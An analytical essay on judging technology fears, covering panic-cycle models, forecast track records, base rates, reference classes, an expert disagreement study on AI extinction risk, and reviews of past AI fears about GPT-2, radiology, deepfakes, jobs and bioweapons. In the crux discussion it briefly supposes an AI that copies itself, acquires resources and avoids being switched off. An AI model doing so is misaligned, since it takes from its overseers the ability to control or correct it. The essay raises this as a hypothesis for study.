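ITIF's *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015) introduced the model for fears about privacy. It was a counterpart to the "hype cycle", the consultancy Gartner's account of how excitement about new products rises and falls. Grady and Castro later applied the model to creative technologies. They describe four stages:

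1. Trusting beginnings: few people know the technology, and fear is low until critics begin to make alarming claims that the public can't check.
2. Rising panic: threatened industries, journalists and politicians repeat the claims until fear reaches its peak, the "height of hysteria".
3. Deflating fears: people use the technology, like it and stop believing the critics.
4. Moving on: the old fears look ridiculous, and the critics turn to something newer.

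In May 2023, Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the second stage of their model of technology panics, before the peak. The model could be used to distinguish justified from unjustified alarm only if technologies that proved harmful followed a different course from those that proved harmless.

Public alarm about leaded petrol rose after the workers' deaths in 1924 and faded after the Surgeon General's committee reported in 1926. By the 1930s leaded petrol had reached the fourth stage, as cheap novels had before it, although it was harming millions of children. Someone who knew only how public alarm rose and fell could not have told leaded petrol apart from cheap novels.

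The model fails this test because it tracks attention rather than harm. Castro (2015), in *The Sky is Not Falling*, illustrates the model by counting press articles about the privacy risks of RFID tags, small chips that identify goods by radio. Such a count can fall because the danger was imaginary, because people dealt with it, or because editors lost interest. It can also fall because a newer medium draws the worry away, which is Orben's explanation.

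The model is also a weak forecast of alarm, because Grady and Castro don't say how long each stage lasts or what level of worry marks the peak. If concern about AI kept growing for ten years, they could still say the peak was yet to come. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a 2012 study for the US Defense Department that warned against forecasts without dates, measures or events that anyone could check.

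One of ITIF's own examples, Google Glass, doesn't follow the whole course, because the public never got used to it. Seven in ten consumers said privacy concerns would stop them using the spectacles, which had a camera and a small display, and Google withdrew them from general sale. Consumers may have judged correctly that they didn't want strangers filming them, though ITIF presents this as fear holding back a useful invention.

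Grady and Castro advise postponing laws aimed at generative AI until the last stage, but they make two concessions that weaken this advice. They accept that many people in the past had legitimate concerns and that society and markets often adapted to reduce the risks. Some of that adaptation consisted of laws, so if legislators always waited until nobody was worried, they would remove one reason earlier fears faded. Waiting makes more sense when a harm appears quickly and people can undo it, which was true of many booking errors but not of lead poisoning.

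*Privacy Panic Cycle*, a comment on the Canadian legal blog Slaw, suggests that a better way to test whether alarm is justified is to compare the new technology's risks with those of the technology people already use. A legislator could do this at any stage without guessing whether the panic had peaked.

### Complacency and the wrong harm

The same habits of thought can also make people underestimate harm. The early internet's engineers judged the network by its first version, which connected researchers who mostly trusted one another, so they built email without a reliable check on who had sent a message. Criminals had little reason to attack a few thousand academics, but they had far more reason to attack billions of people with bank accounts, so each insecure message became more harmful as the network grew. An early warning came in November 1988, when a graduate student's self-copying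 program got out of control and clogged perhaps 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected.

People can also fear a technology too little. From the 1920s to the 1950s, many shoe shops X-rayed customers' feet to check the fit, and children enjoyed looking at their own bones. The machines exposed customers and shop assistants to radiation for very little benefit. People were used to X-rays and associated them with medicine, which may also be why the laypeople in Slovic's study ranked them so far below nuclear power for risk.

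Forecasters may correctly expect trouble and still name the wrong harm. In 1930, anyone worried about refrigerators would have worried about poisoning in the kitchen. CFCs largely removed that danger, but the stability that made them safe indoors also let them reach and damage the ozone layer. A sceptic could therefore correctly cite kitchen poisoning as an exaggerated fear, while a pessimist could correctly cite the refrigerator as a harmful invention.

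### How accurate old technology forecasts were

Hansen and Tickner counted alleged false alarms, but most researchers who score old forecasts have studied predictions about whether and when a technology would exist. These studies mainly concern the pace of technology and provide little evidence about harm.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested what makes such forecasts accurate. They counted a forecast as successful if it missed the event's actual date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 would succeed if the event came between 2007 and 2013. They excluded forecasts of more than 20 years ahead because there were so few.

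Longer-range forecasts did much worse than shorter-range ones, but events were as likely to come later than predicted as earlier. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best for predicting when something would happen, while expert opinion was best for predicting whether it would happen at all. If the same is true of warnings, a wrong date is weak evidence that the event will never happen.

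In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel judged 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967 to appear by the end of the century. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) evaluated 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts they felt competent to judge on a scale from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right).

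Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine*, reviewed predictions by three science fiction writers, mostly for 30 years ahead or more.

| Review | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | The event happened near the predicted year | About 38% for forecasts up to 10 years ahead, 14% for longer ones |
| Albright | The panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% overall, about 80% for computers and communications |
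| Kott and Perconti | A working system existed by 2020 | Average score 0.76 (0.87 for information technologies, 0.65 for physical ones) |
| Karnofsky | The prediction came true | About half for Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, about 35% for Robert Heinlein |

The gap between 14% and 0.76 comes partly from the scoring. Suppose someone in 1995 predicted a weapon for 2020 and an army had it by 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct because the weapon existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong because their rule would allow a margin of seven and a half years, and the weapon arrived at least 15 years early.

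Kott and Perconti's method was generous in other ways. They left out vague predictions and removed qualifications, so "possible if research succeeds" became a plain statement that the technology would be available. They counted a system that worked in tests even if no army had bought it. That is reasonable for measuring technical progress, but a technology that nobody uses does little harm. They consider failing to predict an important technology just as serious an error, but they did not count such failures, so a forecaster could miss the most important invention and still get a perfect score.

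All these reviews depend on judgement. In 2019, on behalf of the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, Luke Muehlhauser looked for useful studies of long-range forecasts. He found only a few, including the three by Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti, and thought they shared many weaknesses. For instance, old forecasts are often too vague to score. Forecasters also seldom stated how confident they were, which matters because someone who called an event 30% likely was not wrong just because it didn't happen.

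Karnofsky says it is unfair to compare the novelists with today's AI forecasters, because the novelists put much less work into their predictions. The programmer Dan Luu came to a harsher view the same year. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he found futurists' record quite bad overall and took it as evidence against long-range prediction today. They disagree partly about how much credit a loosely worded prediction deserves.

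### What forecasters expected of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided some of these problems by asking for probabilities in advance. Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They included experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, as well as superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

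Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
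| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

An event given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise would prove little. Four surprises are stronger evidence, but they aren't four independent mistakes, because all four results depended on how fast language models improved. Anyone who underestimated that would probably be wrong on every question.

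The forecasters underestimated some technologies but overestimated others. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. Anyone who assumed that forecasters are generally too excited about technology, or generally too cautious, would have been wrong about some technologies.

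Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals were no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming no change or assuming the existing trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no more accurate than assuming the trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

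In the AI questions, forecasters predicted how quickly systems would improve at particular tests, not how much harm they would cause. A person could expect rapid progress and little danger, or slow progress followed by disaster, so an error about pace alone doesn't show that a forecaster was wrong about the danger. Pace does affect harm indirectly, since faster progress leaves people less time to correct early faults, write laws and learn new work.

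The institute compared each forecaster's accuracy on short-run questions with the risks to humanity's survival that the person expected by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about the long term.

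## What a record of past fears can say about a new one

Even with a complete and accurate list of past technology fears, someone estimating the probability that a new one will come true would have to decide which past fears resemble it. Those fears are the reference class, and the share of them that came true is the base rate. If 20 of 200 came true, the base rate is 10%, which is a reasonable first guess for the new fear.

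People also need to say which outcome they are counting. Machines have often put particular workers out of a job, but no technology has wiped out humanity. A base rate for one of these outcomes is of very little use for predicting the other.

### From a count to a probability

Even if none of 50 comparable fears came true, it would be rash to give the next one no chance. If one fear in 100 came true, about 60% of lists of 50 would still contain none that did.

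The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. It estimates the chance that an event will happen next time by dividing one more than the number of times it has happened by two more than the number of cases. If none of 50 past fears came true, the estimate for the next one is 1/52, or about 2%. The rule follows from assuming, before looking at the record, that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

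A separate calculation gives an upper limit on the share of such fears that come true. If the share were 6%, the chance that none of 50 fears came true would be 0.94 to the 50th power, or a little under 5%. Statisticians would therefore put the share below about 6% with 95% confidence.

Both figures apply only if the 50 fears are comparable to the new one. If they all concerned entertainment and the new one concerns weapons, neither figure applies. The cases must also be independent, meaning that one outcome does not help to predict another. Complaints that novels, radio, comics and television would corrupt the young are close to being one fear repeated. If the 50 fears were really 10 separate ones, Laplace's rule would give 1/12, about 8%, and the upper limit would rise to 26%.

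The record must also be complete, and most collections of old fears are not. If the compiler left out five fears that came true, the correct count would be 5 out of 55. Laplace's rule would then give 6/57, about 11%, more than five times the original estimate.

With no past cases, the rule gives 1/2, which comes entirely from its starting assumption. That assumption still strongly affects the result when there are only three or four cases.

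### Evidence about the new fear

People usually know something about a new fear besides the class it belongs to. They can use Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, to work out how far that knowledge should move their estimate from the base rate.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 10% of technology fears come true. Suppose also that the engineers who built the technology shared the fear in 60% of the cases that came true, and in 10% of those that did not. A list of 1,000 fears would then look like this:

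| | Engineers shared the fear | Engineers did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came true | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Did not come true | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Of the 150 fears that engineers shared, 60 came true. A new fear therefore has a 40% chance of coming true if engineers share it and about a 5% chance if they do not, compared with 10% when their view is unknown.

The size of the change depends on the ratio of 60% to 10%. Engineers' support is six times as common among true fears as among false ones, so it multiplies the odds by six, from 1:9 to 6:9. If 80% of true fears and 80% of false fears reached the front page, front-page coverage would not change the odds.

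A second piece of evidence with the same ratio would multiply the odds by six again and raise the probability to 80%, but only if it is separate from the first. If engineers sign an open letter and a newspaper then interviews the same engineers, counting both the letter and the interview would count the same evidence twice.

The starting point also matters. Someone who began at 2% would reach only 11% after learning that engineers shared the fear. Nobody has measured these percentages for real technology fears, so the theorem shows how to reason about AI but doesn't supply the numbers.

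### Small chances of very large losses

A fear can justify action even if it is unlikely to come true. Suppose a technology has a 2% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and a safety measure costing $1 billion would halve that chance. On average the measure saves 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, so it is worth buying even though the damage will probably never happen. If the possible damage were $50 billion, the average saving would be $500 million, less than the measure costs. American officials faced a similar choice over swine flu in 1976.

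A sceptic who shows that a fear has only a 2% chance of coming true has not shown that people should ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction, which would kill eight billion people, equals eight million deaths on average, without counting anyone who would have been born later.

This kind of multiplication can also mislead. Anyone can imagine a disaster so large that even a one-in-a-billion chance of it seems to outweigh every ordinary concern, and philosophers have not agreed on when to stop taking such chances seriously. The calculation also has to include how likely the safety measure is to work and its downsides, such as the deaths that result from delaying a technology that would have cured a disease.

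### Choosing the reference class

AI belongs to many classes at once. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who often blogs about AI, compared two of them in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The economist Tyler Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology, as nobody foresaw those of the printing press, and that people should go ahead with AI. Alexander replied that ignorance is no reason to expect safety. His example was a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what it would do, and that would not be reassuring.

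A sceptic might say that there have been about a hundred major inventions since farming began and that none killed everyone. Alexander offered a rival count, in which a more intelligent human species has followed a less intelligent one about a dozen times and the older species has always disappeared. The table applies Laplace's rule to both counts and adds two other reference classes that people use.

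| Reference class | Record | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| All new technologies | None of about 100 major inventions killed everyone | About a 1% chance of extinction |
| Less intelligent human species followed by more intelligent ones | The older species disappeared in about 12 cases out of 12 | About a 93% chance of extinction |
| Technologies whose builders gave warning | A few cases, in some of which the harm occurred | Reason for concern, but no reliable figure |
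| Predictions of human extinction | None has come true | A very low chance, though no survivor could ever have recorded a different result |

Alexander's dozen cases would make a poor estimate, and he did not present them as a serious one. Earlier human species did not build their successors, and some probably evolved into them rather than being wiped out. Many people alive today carry Neanderthal DNA. But the hundred inventions are a doubtful comparison too, because most of them, such as the plough and the sewing machine, could never have killed everyone.

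Warnings from a technology's own builders are a closer match for the worry about AI, since some leading AI researchers share it. In June 1945 a group of scientists on the American atomic bomb project warned that using the bomb without notice would start an arms race, and an arms race followed. Later that year Alexander Fleming, who had discovered penicillin, warned that careless use would breed resistant bacteria, which it did. Paul Berg and his colleagues warned about their own work on recombinant DNA, and the epidemics they feared never came. Nobody has drawn up a full list of such warnings, and three remembered cases can't give a base rate.

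Predictions of human extinction vary widely. The American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return and the world to burn by October 1844. During the Second World War, physicists on the bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated how fast the reaction would lose energy and concluded that it could not sustain itself. Although both predictions were of human extinction, that calculation was far better evidence that the atmosphere would not ignite than the failure of Miller's prophecy was.

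Narrowing a class of past cases removes those that barely resemble the new one, but it can leave too few for reliable statistics. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that still has them. An insurer can do this for drivers of a certain age in a certain town because it insures thousands of them. For the fear that AI will cause human extinction, people disagree even about which broad classes apply.

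Some online debaters call trading rival classes "reference class tennis". Alexander concludes that choosing a base rate is as hard as thinking about the danger in any other way. Combining the classes doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the answer depends mostly on the weights, and people have to defend those by arguing about how AI works. Someone who gives 90% weight to the inventions and 10% to the human species gets a probability of about 10%, while someone who weights them 99% and 1% gets about 2%.

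### The argument from coffee

Alexander criticised a cruder use of history in a 2024 essay. Someone had posted a long thread citing past fears of coffee, including monarchs' fear that coffee houses bred revolution, as a reason to worry less about AI. Alexander called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and said he could not understand why intelligent people found it convincing. One mistaken fear shows only what everybody already knew, that fears can be mistaken.

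Alexander then considered a better version of the argument, that perhaps people tell the coffee story to remind readers of many other false alarms. But readers can also remember tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin, which people worried about too little. The reminder helps only if false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and he thinks nobody has shown that they are.

One story of a past fear that proved unfounded may be a small piece of evidence about a new fear, just as news that an army has good tanks is a small reason to expect it to win. Alexander argued that this depends on how the speaker found the story. Someone who looks for a reassuring story will always find one, so the listener learns almost nothing from it. A story picked at random would be slightly more informative.

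Alexander admitted that people on his own side argue in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear power less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. This example does not show that superintelligent AI is possible, just as the past fear of coffee houses does not show that it is safe. Alexander also noted that the fear of coffee houses was not foolish, because revolutionaries did organise in them.

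Some readers defended a narrower rule, close to Thierer's argument about motives, that threats usually come to nothing when the people announcing them stand to gain. That rule also needs a count of past cases to support it. Other readers objected to Alexander's claim that many predictions of mass death have come true. They doubted that anyone had predicted his examples, which included the Second World War and AIDS, far enough ahead to make them comparable to forecasts about AI.

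Collins and Collins, in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, compare doomsday predictions that came true with those that did not. They argue that legitimate concerns tend to come with practical solutions. Looking for features that separate true warnings from false ones is a sound method, but the presence of a practical solution is a doubtful choice. Influenza killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, when doctors had no vaccine or effective treatment.

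Alexander's criticism does not apply to a fair count of many cases, and there are good reasons to want one. Psychologists call using such a count the outside view. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman was part of a team in Israel writing a school textbook, which its members guessed they would finish in about two years. One of them then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished, and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight more years. The team had planned its own work in detail but ignored how similar projects usually turned out.

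The same mistake can affect predictions of disaster, because a detailed story about AI distracts people from the many detailed stories that never came true. The economist Robin Hanson makes a related point in a reply under *Contra Hanson on AI risk*. He says his critic calls his use of historical trends arbitrary but appeals only to uncertainty, offering no other basis for estimating how fast things will change.

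Hanson is right that uncertainty alone does not make a disaster likely. But the outside view worked for Kahneman because the other teams were doing nearly the same job and someone remembered how long they had taken and how many had failed. A list of old fears about novels, trains and coffee meets neither condition.

### Why nobody can observe a past extinction

The claim "This technology will not kill us all" has always been right, but anyone able to check would find that, because nobody would be left if it had ever been wrong. This is a problem for sceptics who choose between two equally plausible arguments by preferring the one that would have been right at every point in history.

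If 1,000 planets had civilisations like ours, each with a 50% chance of extinction every century, about one civilisation would remain after ten centuries. Its historians would find that no invention had ever killed everyone, and might conclude that their planet was safe. Historians on a safe planet would find the same thing. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow", and argued that it can lead people to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have left no observers.

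Other philosophers dispute this, among them Teruji Thomas in a 2024 paper. To see one reason why, we can add another 1,000 planets, each with a 0.1% chance of extinction per century. About 990 of these civilisations would survive ten centuries, compared with one from the dangerous group. People who did not know which kind of planet they lived on should therefore strongly suspect it was a safe one. On this view, survival is evidence of safety. The two sides disagree about whether people may treat their own existence as something they have learned.

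Survivors can also look for smaller disasters. If inventions often came close to killing everyone, history should include several technological disasters that killed a tenth or a quarter of humanity, and it does not. This is some evidence against a high general risk from technology, but weaker evidence about a technology that could do little damage until it became very capable.

The point about survivors also gives no positive reason to fear AI. Someone in 1460 could have used it to defend the claim that the printing press would end the human race. It doesn't apply to most other fears, because people who lose their jobs or money survive to report it.

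### Sceptics and worriers in the same study

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people with opposite views on AI risk would move closer together if they studied each other's reasons. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes the experiment, which ran in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to the institute's 2022 tournament. Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers took part. The sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The worriers were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff of the grant-maker that funded the study.

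Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. For eight weeks they read background material, argued on a private forum and held video calls in pairs, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worrier spent 31.

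| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worriers | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small change had little to do with the discussions. Six worriers lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously.

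Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. In a final survey, each group described the other's best arguments much as that group did itself. They also agreed about some of the technology. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worrier 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

The participants and organisers also came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", events that would change people's minds if they happened, or failed to happen, by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

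A "yes" would have raised the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, but only to 1%, and the median sceptic saw just a 1% chance of a "yes". Most of the expected narrowing of the gap between sceptics and worriers came from the worriers, who would have lowered their estimates slightly if the answer was "no".

Much of the remaining disagreement seemed to come from the two sides' starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that a long chain of events would have to go wrong before humanity died out. One of them cited Y2K as a frightening theory that had little to do with reality. The worriers started from a different reference class, the many large animals that died out after humans reached their continents. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought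 it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would soon disappear, while the worriers thought it was the claim that people would survive alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

Statisticians call such starting probabilities priors, and Bayes' theorem shows how people with different priors can still disagree after accepting the same evidence. Suppose everyone accepts a finding that is six times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Someone who began at 25% should move to 67%, while someone who began at 0.1% should move only to 0.6%. To reach 20%, the second person would need evidence that is about 250 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't.

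The groups also divided the problem differently. If extinction requires four independent things to go wrong, each with a 30% chance, its probability is below 1%. If survival requires four independent things to go right, each with a 70% chance, the probability of extinction is 76%. Each side can make its conclusion seem natural by choosing which outcome requires every condition to be met.

In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that claims of a large near-term risk of extinction are not very plausible to begin with, and that the evidence so far is not enough to change that. He asks those who make such claims for longer and more rigorous arguments. Alexander similarly says that anyone who calls the danger remote should give a number and defend it.

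The history of technology may matter more to the argument about AI and jobs than to the one about extinction. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyses conversations about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. It traces disagreement about jobs to different views on whether theories based on the past still apply, and disagreement about extinction to different beliefs about how far people can design and control complex systems.

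The forecasting study was small, and the organisers chose people because they disagreed, so its medians do not represent experts or the public. Nobody knows whether anyone can forecast this far ahead, as most of the evidence on forecasting skill covers periods of two years or less. The sceptics were more concerned than their label implies. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The median sceptic saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or some other very severe harm within a thousand years, compared with the median worrier's 40%.

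### A dataset of past warnings

One participant in the study did lower an estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans appeared, so better historical figures can change minds. A contributor to an online forum about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has proposed collecting such figures for technology by spending up to $20,000 on a spreadsheet of past claims that a new technology would bring catastrophe. Each entry would record whether people working on the technology shared the fear, and whether the claim could have survived scrutiny at the time. The contributor asked several people who work on AI safety and found no such dataset, and Hansen and Tickner's list of alleged false alarms is not an adequate substitute.

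Researchers would have to choose the warnings without regard to how they turned out. They could take every warning about a technology that selected newspapers printed in selected years. One team could rate the reasons people gave at the time, and a separate team could find out what happened and whether anyone had taken precautions. The researchers would also need to include some technologies that nobody warned about, to see how often harm came as a surprise.

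The results would still be rough. Suppose the spreadsheet contained ten fears that came true, and engineers had shared six of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. In the invented example above, engineers' support would then raise the probability of a new fear from 10% to between 23% and 49%. The spreadsheet would contain no fears of human extinction that came true, so it could not show how a true warning of extinction differs from a false one.

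## How earlier fears about AI have turned out

The record of fears about AI is short, but earlier ones resemble today's more closely than fears about novels or trains do. To judge a fear fairly, we need to know who stated it and when, and turn it into a claim we can check. We can then judge the claim wrong, partly right, right, or too early to call. Any verdict applies only to the AI systems that existed at the time, because later systems may do what earlier ones could not.

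### The withheld release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any text a user gave it. OpenAI published a small version and held back the full one because it feared people would use the program to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. Newspapers reported that OpenAI thought the program too dangerous to release. The company had been more tentative, calling its decision an experiment.

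If the fear about GPT-2 was right, the release of the full model should have led to a noticeable increase in fake articles or spam. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one in November 2019, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay probably does not explain the lack of evidence, since two computer science graduates had published their own copy of the full model in August and no wave of abuse followed. The fear was therefore a false alarm, but it did little harm because it delayed the release by only nine months.

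People used later models in some of the ways OpenAI had feared. By May 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found more than 1,200 sites publishing AI-written news with little or no human oversight. In 2024 OpenAI closed the accounts of five covert influence campaigns, though it thought none had gained a much larger audience by using its tools.

### Redundant radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people "should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten, and ten years have now passed.

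Hospitals still want radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that radiologists earned an average of about $520,000 a year. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016.

Hinton was closer to the truth about scans. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more breast cancers than those who didn't, and had 44% fewer scans to read. But people still read the scans, and radiologists also advise other doctors and talk to patients. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

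His advice would have done harm if hospitals had followed it. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, almost no new radiologists would have qualified after 2021.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video, made with AI, of something that never happened. In December 2023 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told the Associated Press that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation" in the next year's elections. He added that he couldn't prove it and hoped to be wrong. If he was right, deepfakes should have made up a large share of the false claims that voters saw.

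Fears that AI would flood the 2024 elections with misinformation did not come true. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. The figure is Meta's own and excludes anything the fact-checkers missed. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections, collected by *Wired*, and found that half were not meant to deceive. They thought people could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI.

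Some deepfakes were real attempts to interfere in elections. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden won the primary anyway, and federal regulators fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million.

Precautions may have helped. American regulators banned AI voices in automated calls within weeks, and OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the presidential election. But people could easily find other tools that refused very little, so precautions probably explain only part of the calm.

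Etzioni's forecast was wrong for 2024, although deepfakes did serious harm outside politics. Early that year an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. Pupils in several countries also made fake nude pictures of their classmates. Video tools have improved greatly since then, so 2024 is weak evidence about later elections.

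### Entry-level jobs

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The five years end in May 2030.

The most discussed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. The paper used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare the occupations most exposed to AI, where it can do much of the work, with less exposed ones. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to the less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations had not seen a similar decline.

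In an August 2026 update, the three economists estimated that employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and US unemployment is still far below 10%.

The same relative gap in employment can reflect different numbers of lost jobs, including none. Suppose two groups of occupations each employed 1,000 young people in 2022. If the exposed group now employs 891 and the other employs 1,100, the gap is 19% and the exposed group has lost 109 jobs. If the exposed group still employs 1,000 and the other has grown to 1,235, the gap is also 19%, but neither group has lost jobs.

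The cause is also in dispute. Software job postings began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared that November, as interest rates rose and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Remote work is another possible cause, because people can do many of the jobs most exposed to AI from home. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large company and found that those who sat near their teammates received more comments on their code, which helped junior engineers most. A company whose staff work from home may therefore find beginners harder to train, and hire experienced people instead.

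AI can do much of a receptionist's work, but most receptionists can't work from home, so a decline in employment among young receptionists would point towards AI rather than remote work. In 2025 the Stanford team made a broader check by leaving out every occupation suited to remote work, and the gap remained. Remote work is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it could still explain part of it.

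In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. They found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours by the end of 2024. But their study covers workers of all ages, so it could miss a decline in the hiring of beginners.

It is too early to judge Amodei's forecast. A 19% gap for one age group in some occupations is far short of the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs, but the gap has widened and his deadline is more than three years away.

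### Help for novices in biology

Amodei also made the best-known forecast about biological weapons. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee there was a substantial risk that, within two or three years, AI would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He reasoned that some of the necessary knowledge is hard to find in books or online, and that AI might soon supply it.

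Written tests gave this fear some support. In a 2025 test of practical virology, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. But a person who has the right answer can still fail in the laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested how well novices could do practical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus in a laboratory. The study mainly measured whether they completed the core tasks.

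| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

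So few people finished that the trial could not have detected even a fairly large benefit. Even if ten people in the AI group had completed the core tasks, twice as many as in the other group, chance could have explained the difference. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it is much weaker evidence against a small benefit, or a benefit to people with some training.

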